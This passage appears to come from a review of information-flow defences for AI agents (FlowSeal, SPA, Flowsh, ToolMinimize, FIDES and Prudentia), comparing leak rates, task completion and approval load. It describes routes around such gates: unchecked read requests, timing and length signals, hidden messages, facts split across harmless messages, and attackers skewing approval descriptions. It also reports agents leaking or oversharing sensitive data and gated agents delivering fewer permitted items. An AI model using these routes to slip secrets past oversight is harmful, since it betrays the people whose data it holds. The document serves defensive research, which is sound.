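| What the outsider does | Items leaked with instructions | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Asks the agent to delete false entries from a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Asks for a one-word email reply, while a shared page asks for the details | 43.8% | 2.2% |

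FlowSeal also gives the agent instructions on handling protected records. Shim and colleagues describe these as unnecessary for security, but without them, leakage through the shared page rose from 0.5 to 8.8 percent. The code and the isolated model were still in place, so an agent that attempts more disclosures apparently gets more of them past the gate.

The researchers also tried FlowSeal in their live test on Gmail and Notion accounts, which they had filled with invented data. Leakage was 34.7 percent with PrivacyChecker and zero with FlowSeal, partly because PrivacyChecker's output is only advisory, so the agent could still write to the page.

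The live test used only the request to clean up a list, and it counted only facts that the agent wrote out word for word. It would have missed a paraphrase, or a true entry that the agent left in place. In the example that Shim and colleagues describe, the agent copied three diagnoses into a new block of "verified entries", which a gate can catch much more easily than a silent deletion. The simulated figure of 2.3 percent is therefore a better guide to omission. The study doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the agent completed in the live test, and it excludes prompt injection and traffic analysis.

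For the takeover firm, the most important gap is that FlowSeal's published algorithm runs read requests without checking them. If the firm classed web searches and page visits as reads, the assistant could reveal the deal through the pages it chose to visit. A calendar booking counts as a write and is checked, but the isolated model receives only the protected records and the outgoing text, so it would probably find nothing confidential in a date and a time.

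FlowSeal also protects only what someone has registered. In one simulated conversation, it released a health detail that was missing from the register. Shim and colleagues add that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless, because the gate doesn't track how much the messages reveal in total.

The FlowSeal gate had little effect on ordinary work. Agents completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent under the best set of privacy instructions. Each run took 37 percent longer than without a defence and cost about 11 cents instead of 9. The gate did much worse when sharing was the right outcome. In a test where owners would consent if asked, agents with FlowSeal delivered only 32.7 percent of the requested items, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 percent for agents with other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to agents asking for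 consent less often.

### Checking the whole plan in advance

*SPA*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that writes its complete plan before it uses any tool. Software then works out the label of every step and either accepts or rejects the whole plan. The agent can't add, remove or reorder steps in an accepted plan.

Suppose the plan is to read the memo and book the lawyers if the answer is yes. Because the memo determines which branch runs, the software labels both branches H. The calendar company isn't cleared for H, so the software rejects the plan, whereas FIDES's rules could allow the booking.

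The rejection reveals little. The software compares labels without opening the memo, so it rejects the plan whether the answer is yes or no. FlowSeal's isolated model, by contrast, has to read the secret to decide, so its refusals can reveal the secret, as selective refusals do in conversation. An accepted plan can still fail partway through, for instance because a tool returns data in the wrong form, and such a failure could depend on a secret.

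The system's other addition is storage that keeps labels. It saves each result's content with its label and a description of the content. When the user returns with a new request, the planning model receives only the description. The system retrieves the content, with its original label, while the plan runs. A note that the assistant saved with a secret label on Monday would therefore still be labeled secret on Friday.

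In tests where one request depended on another, agents retrieved the stored result in 89.9 percent of cases where one existed. The figure was 73.4 percent when cases where the agent had failed to store anything were included.

With GPT-5.4 nano, turning on these checks reduced completion of AgentDojo tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent, because the software rejected about half of all plans. Successful attacks fell from four in 949 attempts to none. Writing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all attacks of this kind, but according to the paper, they are a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in storage.

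### Control at the command shell

Some agents can type commands into a computer's shell, and software can't reliably predict what a command will do. A one-line command can start a script that reads hundreds of files and contacts several servers. *Flowsh* (November 2026) therefore tracks each command while it runs.

The software runs the command in a sandbox, a closed environment with monitored access to files and the network. A monitor in the operating system records which files the command opens, and the software combines their labels. The command's changes to files go into a temporary layer, and the software applies them only after checking the final label. A network request can't be undone once it is sent, so a proxy checks each one before it leaves. The software keeps file labels from one conversation to the next.

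Flowsh treats every web request as sending information, even one that only fetches a page, because the server can record the address. If the policy forbids secret data from reaching a site, the proxy blocks the request whatever it contains. Flowsh would therefore stop a revealing page visit that FlowSeal might allow, unless the firm used the either-or policy and the command had read only trusted files.

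The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee that an action is safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8, but completion fell by 7.9 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it cut approvals by a factor of 22.5, and completion fell by 9.7 points. None of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded when the system ran without approvals.

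### Sending a tool only what it needs

Some tool calls are legitimate but contain too much detail. In an example from *ToolMinimize*, a user asks about the weather near her oncologist's office, and the agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer hospital, although the service needs only the city.

To see how common this is, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on 20 everyday tasks. Between 81 and 88 percent of the tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data, and 36 to 76 percent still did after the researchers told the models to share less. Current models may behave differently.

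ToolMinimize rewrites a call before it reaches the tool. It looks for sensitive items, checks which fields the tool requires, and then deletes an item, makes it less specific, replaces it or shortens it. It scores the exposure of each call as

Σ S · E · N,

where S is an item's sensitivity from 1 to 4, E rises from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for a company with no data agreement, and N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. The hospital's name scores 4, and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. After the system replaces all three with "New York, NY", the score is 0.

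On 307 calls from the three models, rewriting reduced the score by 81.2 to 92.0 percent and left the arguments valid every time. However, the score is the researchers' own measure. On their benchmark, the system recognised 70 percent of locations, its best category, but only 43 percent of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and social security numbers.

Rewriting doesn't hide the call itself. If the system changed the title "Halden purchase" to "Appointment", the booking would still be an implicit flow.

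### Which routes remain open

The table assumes that the labels are correct and that the firm applies the confidentiality rule to everything the agent sends, a stricter setting than most of the tests used.

| Design | Restated content | Decisions | Timing and length | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with the secret in a variable | Closed | Closed until the planning model opens the variable or asks about it | Open | Closed |
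| FlowSeal | Mostly closed for registered records | Partly closed for edits, open for read requests | Open | Open if the isolated model misses it |
| *SPA* | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed |
| *Flowsh* | Closed for shell commands | Closed for network requests from the shell | Open | Closed for shell commands |
| *ToolMinimize* | Reduced | Open | Open | Open |

Unlike a label, FlowSeal's isolated model has to recognise a hidden message before it can block one.

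None of the five designs hides the timing or length of messages, so a firm would also need padding. An assistant that researches secret matters on public websites would need to fetch the same pages regardless of the secret. A gate can also add a timing signal. Agents with FlowSeal made about 57 model calls per run instead of 47, partly because they rewrote blocked messages. An eavesdropper might learn to recognise those retries as a sign that a draft contained confidential information.

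### Asking a person

When a check blocks a call the user wants, a person can approve the call. A person can also recognize what a call implies, for example that a booking with takeover lawyers reveals the deal. But an approval request doesn't normally show a well-hidden message or what an eavesdropper could learn from the traffic.

People also tire of permission requests. *Flowsh* cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93 percent of the requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has approved 50 harmless requests is poorly prepared to notice a harmful one.

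Kolluri and colleagues argued in February 2026 that researchers should therefore measure how often a secure agent interrupts people, as well as how many tasks it completes. They proposed two measures. For each completed task i, let vᵢ be the number of tool calls that break the rules and need approval. The approval load is the total,

Σ vᵢ over all completed tasks.

The other measure, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals per task. TCR@0 is the share it completes without any approvals.

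They also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. FIDES doesn't show its planning model the security rules until a call fails. Prudentia shows its planning model the rules for each tool and the label on the model's conversation. Before opening a variable, the model has to give a reason for reading the contents and list the calls it will make next.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which means confirming that the data is safe to act on. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

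The table shows AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The agent in the first row asks for approval before every action with consequences, as many commercial agents do.

| Agent | Approval load | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Labels and rules only | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

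Working alone, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as the agent without labels did with unlimited approvals. This is strong evidence that fixed rules don't have to make an agent less useful if the model can plan around them. With GPT-4o, which was worse at this planning, Prudentia had a higher approval load than FIDES (23.8 compared with 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without help.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve every call in a task that ended successfully, so the results show how much approval an agent needs but not how well people would decide. The approval load also excludes failed tasks, which makes an agent that fails often look better. Planning around the rules also used more computation. With GPT-4o, the average cost of a task rose from about 1 cent or less with labels alone to between 4 and 6 cents with Prudentia.

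### Why a person approves a call and not a document

Prudentia lets a user endorse a document, which raises the trust in it, but not declassify it, which would lower its secrecy. Declassification is the natural counterpart of endorsement, but Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether to declassify a document depends so much on the situation.

If the finance director confirms that an email contains no planted instructions, that remains true whatever the assistant does with the email next. But if she removes the takeover memo's label so that the assistant can book the lawyers, the assistant could also mention the deal in the staff newsletter. She meant to release one fact to one company, but there is no longer a label to record that limit.

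As a compromise, FlowSeal lets an owner consent to share particular records with a particular recipient, and then treats that recipient as trusted for those records. This reduces repeated requests, but the permission may remain after it is no longer needed. For example, a bank that needs the memo this week for a loan could still receive updates to it after the firm has chosen another lender, unless someone withdraws consent.

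Approval requests can mislead people too. An attacker who controls a document may be able to influence the description the user reads before deciding whether to approve. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the source of the data, which an attacker can't change, but they leave the design of such a screen to future work.

### Fixed rules or a small accepted leak

The case for fixed rules is strongest when someone is trying to get around them. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers defeated a combination of two model-based defences every time and got past 12 others with similar ease. Even a low average leak rate doesn't protect against an attacker who keeps trying. FlowSeal leaked 2.3 percent of items when an outsider asked the agent to clean up a list. If every attempt had an independent 2.3 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would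 have about a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts on the same record are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much lower.

One argument for accepting a small leak is that as labels spread, strict checks block much of an assistant's work. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, label checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 93 to 20 percent, and FIDES raised it only to 48 percent. A firm whose assistant fails this often may switch the checks off or tell staff to approve everything, and either choice could leak more than a gate that makes occasional mistakes. Fixed rules also depend on correct labels, so if someone files the takeover memo as public, every check will let it through.

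However, most of the measured losses come from rules against untrusted data, not rules about secrecy. In its tests, FIDES hid data only when the source was untrusted, and *SPA* reports that most of its rejections had the same cause. Prudentia's tests let an agent send confidential data to anyone as long as no untrusted data had influenced the call. A firm that also wanted to prevent its assistant's own mistakes would need a stricter policy. Some tasks would then need approvals that these tests didn't count, though a firm with few secrets might hardly notice them.

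How much leakage a firm can accept depends on the secret. Leaking one customer's order history in a thousand would be a serious but limited failure, so a gate that lets most work continue may be reasonable for customer correspondence, but it is a poor choice for the takeover memo, where one leak can reveal everything. The firm could apply strict labels to the few such documents, keep them in variables the planning model can't read, and ask the finance director about the one or two calls that must depend on them.
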